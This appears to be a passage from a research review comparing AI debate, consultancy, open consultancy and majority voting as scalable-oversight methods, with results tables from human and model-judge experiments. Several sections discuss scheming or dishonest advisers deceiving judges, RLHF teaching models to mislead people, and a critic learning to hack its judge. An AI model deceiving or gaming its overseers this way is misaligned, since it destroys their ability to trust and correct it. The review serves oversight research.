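In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) gives reason to doubt the third step of the argument, that deference is no oversight. He proposes putting the oversight in training, where an adviser learns to choose a side and be as convincing as possible to a judge who assesses its arguments. After training, the user simply trusts the adviser's choice. If the best case for the right answer is more convincing than the best case for the wrong one, and the adviser knows this, even a scheming adviser does best by choosing the right answer.

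A commenter on the proposal replied that how convincing an argument is depends on the protocol. A non-expert might find a one-sided proof that √3 is rational as plausible as a proof that it is irrational, but in a debate would have to choose between them. The dispute is therefore about whether p_true exceeds p_false when the judge hears only one side, which the sign of the ASD shows. In the mathematics test, p_true exceeded p_false on average under Propaganda, though the agents had only been prompted to persuade.

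The fourth step also proves less than it seems to. Plain accuracy rewards deference, but Youden's J does not, because a judge who accepts every answer gets a J of zero. If the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, the average of p_true − p_false equals J, and the Brier version of the ASD is twice J. In practice, the two measures differ in where the wrong answers come from. Studies that use J or the Matthews coefficient usually take the proposer's own mistakes, while the ASD uses falsehoods that the experimenter assigns. Using the proposer's own mistakes doesn't require a model to lie on request, but it cannot show how the judge would cope with a model that lies deliberately.

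### Proposer accuracy

Proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is correct, whether or not the judge accepts it. The measure is mainly useful for studying training, because in an experiment that only prompts models, a critic who speaks after the answer is final cannot change it. Wells, Velja and colleagues used it as their main measure in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026) because they expect people to use the trained model's answers without holding a debate.

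The proposer improved while the judge's verdicts became less accurate. The critic had learned to attack every answer harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers.

A less accurate judge can be more useful for training because a model can learn from differences in reward even when most rewards are low. Suppose 75 percent of a model's answers are correct. A judge that accepts every answer is 75 percent accurate. A harsh judge that accepts 30 percent of the correct answers and 10 percent of the wrong ones is only 45 percent accurate. But only the harsh judge gives correct answers a higher average reward than wrong ones, so only its verdicts can train the model to be right more often.

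Measuring proposer accuracy requires knowing the right answers. The measure can also miss flawed reasoning because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, a model can reason badly and still reach a correct final answer.

### Which measure to use

When a protocol labels answers, the most useful figures are its two error rates, reported separately. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats the false-pass rate, the rate at which a judge passes failed work, as the figure that matters for deployment, because wrongly discarding good work is merely inefficient. If a study needs a single number, balanced accuracy is a reasonable summary. Readers who know the mix of correct and incorrect answers and how much harm each error does can use the two rates to calculate the expected loss directly.

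For training, the result that matters is the proposer's accuracy on new questions, tracked over the whole run rather than only at its peak. J or the Matthews coefficient can show whether the judge is getting worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The ASD is a sensible preliminary check before a training run, provided the agents try hard to defend false answers.

When a protocol is meant to help a person decide, it should be judged by the accuracy of the final decision. The person should decide more accurately with the protocol than by working alone or by simply accepting the model's answer, which is a legitimate alternative under this measure. The sandwiching tasks that Bowman and colleagues use leave room to improve on both.

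Even then, it helps to report the overseer's accuracy separately for cases where the model is right and where it is wrong, as Kenton and colleagues did. Suppose a model is right 84 percent of the time. One overseer accepts 98 percent of its correct answers and catches 23 percent of its mistakes, while another accepts 90 percent and catches 65 percent. Both make the right decision 86 percent of the time. If the model's accuracy dropped to 50 percent on harder questions and these rates stayed the same, the first would be right 60.5 percent of the time and the second 77.5 percent.

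## Debate compared with a judge working alone

The simplest test of debate is whether a judge reaches the right verdict more often after reading a debate than when working alone. The answer depends on why the judge needs help. In an information gap, the debaters can read something the judge cannot, such as the story a question is about. In an ability gap, everyone has the same material, but the debaters are better at the task. Scalable oversight is mainly a response to ability gaps, but the clearest early gains from debate came from experiments with information gaps.

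### Short debates written by people

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. They kept two options per question, the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and hired 14 freelance writers to argue for them. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the passage. When a judge chose the answer a writer had argued for, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong.

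The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question. They could look at the story during that time, so the gap came from haste and not from a hidden text. Each judge saw some questions with the story alone, some with the excerpts added, and some with both the excerpts and the arguments. The results differed slightly with the kind of reader who had found the wrong answer tempting when the researchers selected it:

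| What the judge had | Tempting to hurried and careful readers | Tempting to hurried readers only | Tempting to careful readers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Story and excerpts | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Story, excerpts and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

Judges did one to five points better with the story, excerpts and arguments than with the story alone. But the excerpts without the arguments helped more in every comparison, and the researchers concluded that the arguments had no clear effect. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading.

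Debate may have failed here because the two sides never answered each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They also chose the better half of a pool of 32 judges and allowed five minutes per judgment. Judges who had the story and excerpts were right 74.8 percent of the time. Those who also had the arguments were right 72.8 percent of the time after the first round and 72.2 percent after the second.

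Judges could also abstain. When the payment scheme encouraged them to abstain unless they were at least 75 percent sure, wrong answers were about equally common with arguments (13.3 percent) and without them (13.7 percent). None of the differences in accuracy with and without arguments was statistically significant. Poor writing is an unlikely explanation, since two people rated a sample of the arguments for quality and gave them an average score above seven out of ten.

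The baseline in the second study already included the excerpts, which are part of what a judge receives in a debate. The study therefore measured the benefit of adding the arguments, rather than the full benefit of debate over an unaided judge.

### Hidden stories and verified quotes

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, obtained a large gain on QuALITY with models as debaters. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story, which the judge never saw, and argued for opposite answers over three rounds, in at most 900 words in total. For each speech, a debater wrote 16 drafts and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked exact matches as verified, and the judge was told to trust only those.

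| Judge | GPT-4-Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, without the story | 48% | 60% |
| After a debate, without the story | 76% | 88% |
| With the story | 92.5% | 89% |

The team summarized such results with a measure called "performance gap recovered", which is the protocol's gain over the unaided judge divided by the gain from reading the story. For the model judge, this is (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 63 percent.

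For people, the same calculation gives 97 percent, but this is much less reliable. Nobody could judge the same question twice, so the 60 percent comes from a separate set of 24 questions, while the debates covered 47. The 89 percent comes from the QuALITY paper, which tested different readers. Khan and colleagues expected people who read the story to score above 89 percent on their questions, because they had kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly.

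The unaided judge model did no better than chance, which is unsurprising because it had to choose between two plausible claims about a story it had never seen. Almost any reliable information about the story should improve its accuracy.

When the researchers made debaters more persuasive, for example by letting them choose from more drafts, judges also became more accurate. This happened because the debaters improved more at arguing the true side than the false one. The result is encouraging because training would teach debaters to persuade the judge. But these models had already been trained to be honest, and the researchers were unsure whether the result would hold for deceptive ones.

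Debate failed in tests where nothing was hidden from the judge. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, it did worse than the best method of prompting a single model on nine of ten benchmarks. The exception was TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Debates between GPT-4 debaters did not help Claude 2 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the debaters seemed to know too little to argue persuasively.

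### Nine tasks, with and without hidden text

Kenton and colleagues designed their 2024 study to cover both kinds of gap. It had nine tasks with 128 questions each and took about five million model calls. Every question offered two answers. Three tasks hid an article from the judge:

- QuALITY;
- BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles;
- a version of GPQA in which the debaters could read an expert's explanation of the answer.

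In five text tasks, the judge had the same information as the debaters. These were MMLU, TruthfulQA, the ordinary version of GPQA, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and PrOntoQA (artificial logic puzzles). The ninth task, MMMU, combined college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

The six protocols were assigned and open debate, assigned and open consultancy, and the judge answering alone with or without the article. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Debate with assigned sides compared with the unaided judge as follows:

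| Judge | Article hidden | Text tasks, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the image questions, and the difference was not significant on those either (p = 0.11). When a question came with an article, every judge, including the weakest, did best by simply reading it.

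The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. The usual threshold for one comparison is 0.05. With four judges, a cautious correction lowers it to 0.0125, and the result for GPT-3.5 does not meet that threshold. The evidence that debate helps when nothing is hidden from the judge is therefore weak, even in the one favorable case.

The researchers considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters, so there was no ability gap to overcome. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Irving and Askell's earlier idea that debate may help only judges above some minimum level of ability, which supports excluding Gemma 7B. Even with both models excluded, one of the remaining judges showed a small gain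 and the other showed no clear gain.

A review of 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 misjudged suggests why debate helped so little. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's case, but the judge did not use this. The other twelve were about questions from TruthfulQA, and in six of them the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater exploited the ambiguity.

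Kenton and colleagues also suspected that the judge models' training favored answering questions directly, a much more common task than assessing a debate. They proposed training models specifically to judge debates. Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict either made no clear difference or lowered their accuracy.

Neither extra drafts nor extra rounds helped, and the team regarded both results as mildly bad signs for debate as a training method. Choosing the most persuasive draft is an easy way to approximate what training would do, and debaters can expose each other's errors in the later rounds. Khan and colleagues had similarly found that model judges did best after one or two rounds and that weaker judges got worse as the debate continued. The result for extra rounds may not extend to training, since Kenton and colleagues found in their 2026 experiments that a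 deliberately weakened judge benefited from an extra turn in which the proposer answered the critic.

Stronger debaters raised judge accuracy only slightly in the 2024 study. The effect Khan and colleagues had found on QuALITY appeared on the tasks with hidden articles but was hard to see on the others.

### When the model chooses its side

For the open protocols, Kenton and colleagues reused existing debates and consultancies, selecting those in which the assigned answer happened to match the model's own choice.

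Judges sided with the model's choice at least as often when a lone consultant presented it as when an opponent challenged it. Judges who heard only the consultant were somewhat more accurate than judges who saw a debate when the model's choice was right, but much less accurate when it was wrong.

Overall accuracy still did not favor debate. With hidden articles, judges were more accurate after open consultancy. On the other tasks, the two methods were about equal for the strongest judge, and the weaker judges did better with consultancy. This is because the model usually chose correctly. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, it was right 84 percent of the time, so a judge who lost one percentage point of accuracy on its right choices would have to gain 5.25 points on its wrong ones to break even. On the image questions, where the model was right only 71 percent of the time, a gain of 2.4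 points would be enough. As a safeguard against the stronger model's errors, debate should therefore be most useful on questions that this model often gets wrong.

### The mathematics experiments of 2024

A smaller set of experiments in 2024 used school mathematics to test the ability gap. The researchers generated 100 wrong answers to GSM8K problems, with supporting proofs, and had each judge choose between the right answer and the wrong one. The four judges ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o. Seven models served as debaters, and each side gave one speech.

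Debate did not consistently beat the judge alone, and it was only slightly better than consultancy. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate. Some judges seemed to favor related models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, sided most often with the debater that was a copy of itself.

With 100 questions, a measured accuracy of about 80 percent has a standard error of about four points. Experiments of this size can therefore easily miss a gain as small as the one Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues later measured on the same benchmark. Together, the results are compatible with a small benefit for some judges, but not with a gain close to the 28 points found on hidden stories.

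### Better checking or delivery of evidence

In a debate about a story the judge can't read, the debaters can help by relaying facts from the story or by making arguments that help the judge reason about those facts. Only the second kind of help would carry over to an ability gap, where the judge already has all the material but is less able than the debaters to reason about it.

Most of the evidence suggests that debate helps mainly by giving the judge relevant quotes from the source text. Khan and colleagues compared debates that contained only quotes, only arguments, or both. The model judge was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because any prose made the wrong answer easier to defend. Parrish and colleagues found a similar pattern in two studies of people, who benefited from excerpts but not from arguments.

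In a survey of 16 human judges from the 2024 experiments, 81 percent said they too relied mostly on quotes to decide. The most common fault in debates that people judged wrongly, present in 67 percent, was that the honest debater used evidence poorly, usually by choosing weak quotes. Kenton and colleagues likewise attributed most of the accuracy on QuALITY to the quote checker rather than the argument, and doubted that people supervising superhuman AI would have such a tool.

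A single consultant had the same verified quotes available, but the model judge was right only 54 percent of the time after consultancy, compared with 76 percent after debate. Assigned consultancy is a weak baseline, but the difference still suggests that an opponent also helps by supplying passages the other side leaves out. In 74 percent of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

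Whether giving the judge the story would use fewer resources than debate depends on the judge. For a model judge, this debate uses more tokens than reading the story and is less accurate. The median story is about 7,000 tokens long, and a model that read it once would be right 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent with debate. The debaters need the story in their input for each of six speeches, which takes about 42,000 tokens before they write 16 drafts of each speech.

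A human judge can save time by reading the debate instead of the story. At typical reading speeds, a story of that length takes 19 to 23 minutes and the debate takes three to four. If the judge's time costs a dollar a minute, the debate saves at least 16 dollars on a single question, and the judge may be nearly as accurate as someone who read the story. But if the judge has six questions about the same story, reading it once takes no longer than reading six debates.

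The hidden-text experiments are therefore a reasonable model of one practical problem, where a person must decide something about a collection of documents too large to read and a program can verify quotations from it. They are a poor model of cases where the stronger AI relies on knowledge from its training, because such knowledge is not easy to cite or verify, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge.

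Researchers hid the text for practical reasons. A judge that can see everything can ignore the debate and answer from its own knowledge, so the experiment may reveal little about the protocol. Hiding the text also let Khan and colleagues use the most capable model available as the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adds that hiding the text leaves the judge's reasoning intact. That is convenient in an experiment, but it removes the main difficulty of overseeing a more able system. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call hidden information a poor proxy for a difference in ability, because even a knowledgeable judge can fall for a sufficiently sophisticated lie.

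### Results from 2025 and 2026

These early experiments used models that are now several generations old. Later work has confirmed some of their findings for model judges, but its results favor debate more when people are the judges.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in assessing claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after they read a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debaters with no hidden text argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, and people's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. This conflicts with the null results of 2022, although the debaters were now advanced models and the judges did not have the source texts that Parrish and colleagues had provided.

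The 2026 gain was measured from a starting point below chance, because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic. Even after the debate, the group's accuracy was only about eight points above chance. Both studies also questioned the same people twice, and seeing a question again might change some answers by itself. But accuracy did not improve in either study when people heard a single consultant instead of a debate, so the repeated questioning is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

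Results remain mixed when model judges can see all the information. The 2026 study found gains for some judges and losses for others, much as Kenton and colleagues had two years earlier. Jiang and colleagues tested standard debate on three sets of expert-level questions, using cases where two advisers disagreed and one was right. The judges were right 49.2 percent of the time, no better than the 50 percent expected from choosing between the advisers at random, though the advisers' disagreement probably made these questions harder than average. The conditions of a debate may matter more than the average result. Elasky and colleagues found gains over consultancy, with all information visible, when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims.

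*VeRA* (2026) reports the largest recent gain over a single judge. The systems it tested marked 195 proposed answers to 58 problems as correct or incorrect. A single GPT-5.2 judge was right about 73 percent of the time over three runs, compared with 87 to 89 percent for a debate system. The published counts imply that only 58 of the answers were correct, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 70 percent. Youden's J, which is zero for such a judge, rises from about 0.34 for the single judge to 0.62 for debate. The single judge accepted an average of 25 wrong answers per run, compared with three for the debate system.

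This is a substantial improvement, and it does not appear to come from harsher verdicts, because the debate system also rejected fewer correct answers. But the debate system used up to 25 model calls per answer, while the single judge used one. The researchers attribute the gain to the exchange and the additional calls together. The experiment did not include 25 independent verdicts from the single judge, which would have helped separate the two effects.

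## Debate compared with a single adviser

Almost any informed adviser can help a judge who lacks information, so researchers also compare debate with consultancy, which uses only one adviser. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this baseline as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training AI assistants, which rewards a model based on people's ratings. If the raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, the model learns to give convincing answers rather than correct ones. Consultancy simulates this failure by assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

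Studies still commonly assign the consultant an answer to defend. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) adopted this design from Michael and colleagues, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also assigns the consultant a verdict.

### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team, to act as debaters, consultants and judges. The questions came from the hard part of QuALITY, and the judge could not see the story. Between rounds, the judge could question the advisers and decided whether to continue. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 each time the judge continued. Each debater could write 750 characters per round, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes. A consultant had double these limits, so both protocols allowed the same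 amount of argument per round. In some sessions GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, but the judges were always people.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Characters per round | 1,319 | 1,004 | 1,188 | 926 |
| Quoted characters per round | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
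| Judge's score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

With human advisers, judges were ten percentage points more accurate after debates than after consultancies (p = 0.04). The paper describes debates as 68 percent as long as consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds. But debaters wrote more per round, so the averages imply that judges read about 89 percent as much argument. Debate mainly saved judges rounds of questioning, and they said consultancies felt considerably harder to judge. However, each debate needed two experts who had read the story, while a consultancy needed only one.

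A judge who reported 50 percent and stopped immediately would score −1. Only human debate averaged better than that, because the score includes a penalty for extra rounds and a heavy one for confident mistakes.

Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40 percent of the time. In 52 percent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. GPT-4 was much less effective at deceiving judges, who were right 87 percent of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74 percent when it defended the right one. It also quoted less than half as much as human consultants did and often repeated itself.

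Accuracy was 78 percent under GPT-4 debate and 80 percent under GPT-4 consultancy, a difference that was not significant. When people replaced GPT-4, accuracy rose to 84 percent under debate and fell to 74 percent under consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that debate improves as advisers become more skilled while consultancy gets worse, but neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from the human ones. Data collection was also uneven, since debates began in February 2023 and consultancies only in June, and the group of debaters changed in between. The ten-point advantage of human debate over human consultancy is good evidence that an opponent can help, but it is a single result close to the threshold of significance. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also found no advantage for debate over consultancy when a newer model was the judge.

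### Who chooses the answer

The rule that assigns the wrong answer half the time has a large effect on the baseline. Suppose a share r of the advice is right, and the judge accepts right advice with probability a and wrong advice with probability b. Then

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − b)

A judge that trusts all advice has a = b = 1, so its accuracy equals r. That is 50 percent with an assigned consultant, and 90 percent with one that chooses freely and is right 90 percent of the time.

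Even partial trust in consultants limits a judge's accuracy. If half the consultants are assigned the wrong answer and the judge agrees with consultants 90 percent of the time, it can be right at most 60 percent of the time, because it must accept at least 80 percent of the wrong advice. Arnesen, Rein and Michael point out in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that the model judge used by Khan and colleagues agreed with its strongest consultants more than 90 percent of the time. Much of debate's large lead in that study may therefore reflect the judge's tendency to believe consultants too readily.

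The formula also shows how much the 2023 human result depends on how often the consultant is right. If the consultants were right half the time, the judges accepted about 88 percent of right advice and 40 percent of wrong advice. Had the consultants been right 90 percent of the time, judges who accepted advice at the same rates would have been right 85 percent of the time, slightly more often than after a debate. The two methods would be equally accurate if the consultants were right about 86 percent of the time.

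In *Open consultancy*, Roger argued that researchers should replace the assigned baseline with trained open consultancy. Because open consultancy is simpler than debate, he wrote, anyone proposing a debate protocol should check that the protocol does better. He also argued that open consultancy can beat debate when the judge's reactions are noisy. Suppose the case for the right answer is on average 0.1 units more convincing than the case for the wrong one, but the judge's reaction to each case varies randomly with a standard deviation of one unit. After a debate, the judge picks the right answer only about 53 percent of the time. An adviser that cannot predict the variation gets the highest expected reward by always choosing the side with the higher average, so it is right every time.

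The example assumes that hearing the two cases together does not change how convincing either is, an assumption Roger called somewhat unrealistic. The adviser would also need roughly 800 trials on each side to learn about the small average advantage from noisy rewards. Roger gave a 70 percent chance that trained open consultancy would beat debate on QuALITY.

One of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments replied that the 50 percent rule was for measurement, and that nobody intended to use assigned consultancy in practice. When a model is usually right, deferring to it already scores well, which makes differences between oversight methods harder to detect. The researcher added that open consultancy should be compared with open debate, in which training also teaches the model which answer to defend. Roger accepted that the assigned form is useful for "debugging" debate, but he maintained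 that a study of how best to use an untrusted expert should compare debate with the best alternative that is robust to scheming. A developer deciding whether debate is worth its cost needs that comparison too, so beating assigned consultancy isn't enough.

The opposing case concerns dishonest advisers. Akbir Khan, who gave the example of the two proofs about √3, worried about questions where a falsehood is more convincing to a judge who hears only one side. A scheming adviser who can choose a side will defend the falsehood every time, while one who is assigned a side has to defend the truth half the time. Roger had partly anticipated this in a post, noting that the user would do better to decide such questions at random. That advice helps only if the user knows which questions are affected.

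Assigned consultancy partially tests whether the truth is more convincing. When right and wrong advice are equally common, accuracy exceeds 50 percent only if judges accept right advice more often than wrong advice. In the human experiment, judges accepted right advice more often by about 48 percentage points, even though skilled debaters were defending the falsehoods. On average, an adviser seeking approval would have done best by telling the truth, but the average doesn't show whether this was true of any particular question. Training could also erode the advantage. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on human approval can make a model better at convincing people without making it correspondingly more correct. The open-consultancy results of Kenton and colleagues don't show whether such training would erode the advantage, since their consultants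 weren't trained to persuade.

During training, the judge may learn that the adviser usually chooses well and come to trust it completely, which would make the rewards useless for training. Roger's solution is to train the judge on assigned consultancies, so that it assesses the argument and ignores the fact that the adviser chose it.

### People with a chat assistant

Bowman and colleagues ran an early form of open consultancy in 2022. People answered four-option questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter model that could give any answer. One task used MMLU exam questions, and the other used QuALITY with a five-minute limit, which is too short to read the story.

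| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The pairs scored about ten points higher than the assistant alone, even though the assistant's best method already chose among 20 samples of its reasoning. On MMLU, conversations averaged 10.9 turns and two restarts. People found it useful to restart and ask about each option separately to look for inconsistencies. On QuALITY, they asked for quotes and checked them against the story.

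The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and four people per task. The researchers had excluded a fifth person from each task who did better alone than the model. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, although their accuracy barely improved between the first and second halves. The assistant was wrong about a third of the time, which left room for people to improve on it. It wasn't trying to deceive them, but they sometimes confidently accepted its false claims. The study shows that people who consult one adviser can do better than if they simply deferred to it, but it did not test debate or a dishonest adviser.

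### Two advisers who do not answer each other

Double consultancy gives the judge a case for each answer but no replies, so comparing it with debate shows what the exchange adds.

Arnesen and colleagues made this comparison with trained models. A version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters argued about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. During training, the model wrote two versions of a speech, and the training favored the one that made the judge more confident in the assigned side. Training never used the correct answers. A separate consultant model learned the same way but without an opponent. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on earlier verdicts because the original version agreed with consultants 72 percent of the time.

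| Protocol | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Two speeches for one assigned answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Both sides separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, including replies | 77% |

Seven of debate's nine points over single consultancy therefore came from the judge hearing both sides, even when the advisers did not respond to each other. Ensembled consultancy helps because it corrects for a judge's general tendency to be too trusting or too skeptical. If the judge finds both advisers convincing, but gives the adviser for A a 70 percent chance of being right and the adviser for B an 80 percent chance, B is chosen.

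Replies seem to have added little to accuracy. Judges were as accurate after debates with one speech per side, which leave no room for a reply, as after debates with two, and the shorter debates need half as many speeches. To the judge, a debate with one speech per side is identical to double consultancy with one speech per side. Yet in the second half of training, judges reached more accurate verdicts when the speeches came from debate-trained models than when they came from consultancy-trained models, and the difference was significant at every checkpoint except the last. Debate's remaining advantage therefore appears to come at least partly from training against an opponent.

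The models' behavior fits this explanation. Training debaters nearly doubled the number of words they quoted and raised judge accuracy by four points. Consultants quoted less as training went on, and by the end 98 percent of the quotes in their second speech repeated quotes from their first. Their training produced no clear trend in judge accuracy.

Before this competitive training, the debate model picked the right side 66 percent of the time when it chose for itself. Debate led double consultancy by only 0.3 points on the questions the model got right and by 3.7 points on those it got wrong, so debate's small overall advantage came mostly from the questions where oversight is needed. Debate also did better than deferring to the model's own choice, though the model had not been trained to choose. The judge was a much more capable model than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was not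 having the story, so these results may not carry over to cases where the judge is less capable than the debaters.

For checking a trained model's answers, two independent arguments appear to offer most of the benefit of a debate, and the advisers can write them at the same time. The case for having an opponent is stronger during training.

### When one adviser is enough

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* sets out conditions under which a person can safely rely on one adviser, even a dishonest one. The person must be able to run checks that have a known chance of exposing a false claim whatever the adviser says. The person must also carry out each check reliably, and have time for enough of them. Suppose a false claim passes a correctly executed check with probability at most q, and the person executes the check correctly with probability at least c. The chance that a false claim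 passes is then at most

q̄ = 1 − c × (1 − q)

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check. Each passed check multiplies the evidence by 1/q̄, and the person accepts once the evidence reaches 1/δ. The probability of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ. This rule doesn't guarantee that the person will accept a true claim, because an honest adviser may give an inadequate reply or the person may make a mistake. Each additional check adds another chance to reject a true claim.

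Checking a product of two matrices can meet both requirements. Instead of multiplying the matrices, the person can use a short randomized test that a wrong product passes at most half the time. In the paper's example, five such tests accept a false claim at most 3.3 percent of the time and a true claim at least 91 percent of the time. With the same total effort, multiplying the matrices directly lowers the bound on false acceptance only to 6.2 percent, which misses the 5 percent target. These figures depend on untested assumptions about how often people make mistakes.

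A conference schedule with 100 requirements is much harder to check. If only one requirement fails, a random check has a 1 percent chance of covering it. If checks are 90 percent reliable and the person will accept at most a 5 percent chance of approving a bad schedule, they need 332 passed checks. An opponent who knew which requirement failed could name it, and the person would have to check only that one. A second adviser is therefore most valuable when errors are hard to find but easy to confirm.

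The paper also reports simulations with prompted models, but the models did not follow the checking procedure, so the results do not test its guarantees. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about GPQA science questions. When Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6 percent of cases, or 9 percent when Sonnet also knew that the judge was a smaller model. When Sonnet answered freely, Haiku accepted 67 percent of its correct first answers and 15 percent of its wrong ones, counting only answers that Sonnet never changed.

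On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, Haiku accepted 25 percent of the correct answers and 32 percent of the wrong ones, so its approval was not evidence that an answer was right. On the same questions, with GPT-5.5 as adviser, Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge accepted 74 percent of the correct answers and 37 percent of the wrong ones.

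## Debate compared with more samples and a majority vote

An overseer who can make several model calls can use them to sample independent answers and take a majority vote. This is an obvious alternative to a more elaborate protocol because it needs no second adviser, exchange of arguments or judge.

### Why voting works and when it fails

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. A vote over an odd number n of samples is right when more than half of them are right:

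P(vote is right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k above n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n.

| Each sample is right | Nine votes | 21 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 27% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 73% | 83% |
| 70% | 90% | 97% |

Voting magnifies whatever tendency the model already has. If the model is more often wrong than right, extra samples make the result worse.

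With more than two options, the right answer only has to be the most common one to win the vote. A model that is right 30 percent of the time can still gain from voting if its mistakes are scattered over many wrong answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that the vote's accuracy approaches 100 percent as the number of samples grows, provided the right answer is the most likely one. But their guarantee applies only when the number of samples exceeds K/Δ², where K is the number of options and Δ is the right answer's lead over the next most likely. With four options and a lead of ten percentage points, that means more than 400 samples, so the theorem is of little use for predicting the accuracy of votes with five or nine.

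The formula also assumes that every question is equally hard. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time on three fifths of the questions and 15 percent of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is still 60 percent. A majority vote of nine samples would get nearly all the easier questions right and nearly all the harder ones wrong, so its accuracy would be 60.2 percent. Almost the whole 13-point gain disappears because the samples tend to be wrong on the same questions.

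Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, measured the limits of majority voting for one small model. They drew 128 answers to each of 12,032 difficult exam questions, sorted them into 16 groups of eight, and took each group's most common answer. A majority vote over the 16 group answers was right 40.7 percent of the time. On 55 percent of the questions, none of the group answers was right, so no method of choosing among them could have succeeded.

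The paper's own method gave more weight to groups whose eight answers agreed. It moved part of the weight of less certain groups to groups with similar reasoning. This raised accuracy to 42.2 percent with the same samples, so a plain count isn't the most accurate way to vote.

### Multi-agent debate against the same number of answers

Most comparisons with voting test multi-agent debate, which also ends in a vote. They therefore measure what the agents gain by reading each other's answers and revising their own.

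Du and colleagues proposed the method in 2023 and reported large gains. They compared it with a vote over three answers, one for each agent, although the agents produced nine answers during the debate. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same prompts and a version of GPT-3.5, using all 1,319 GSM8K test problems instead of the 100 that Du and colleagues had used. A single answer was right 76.7 percent of the time. A vote over three answers scored 82.5 percent, the full debate scored 83.0 percent, and a vote over nine answers scored 88.2 percent.

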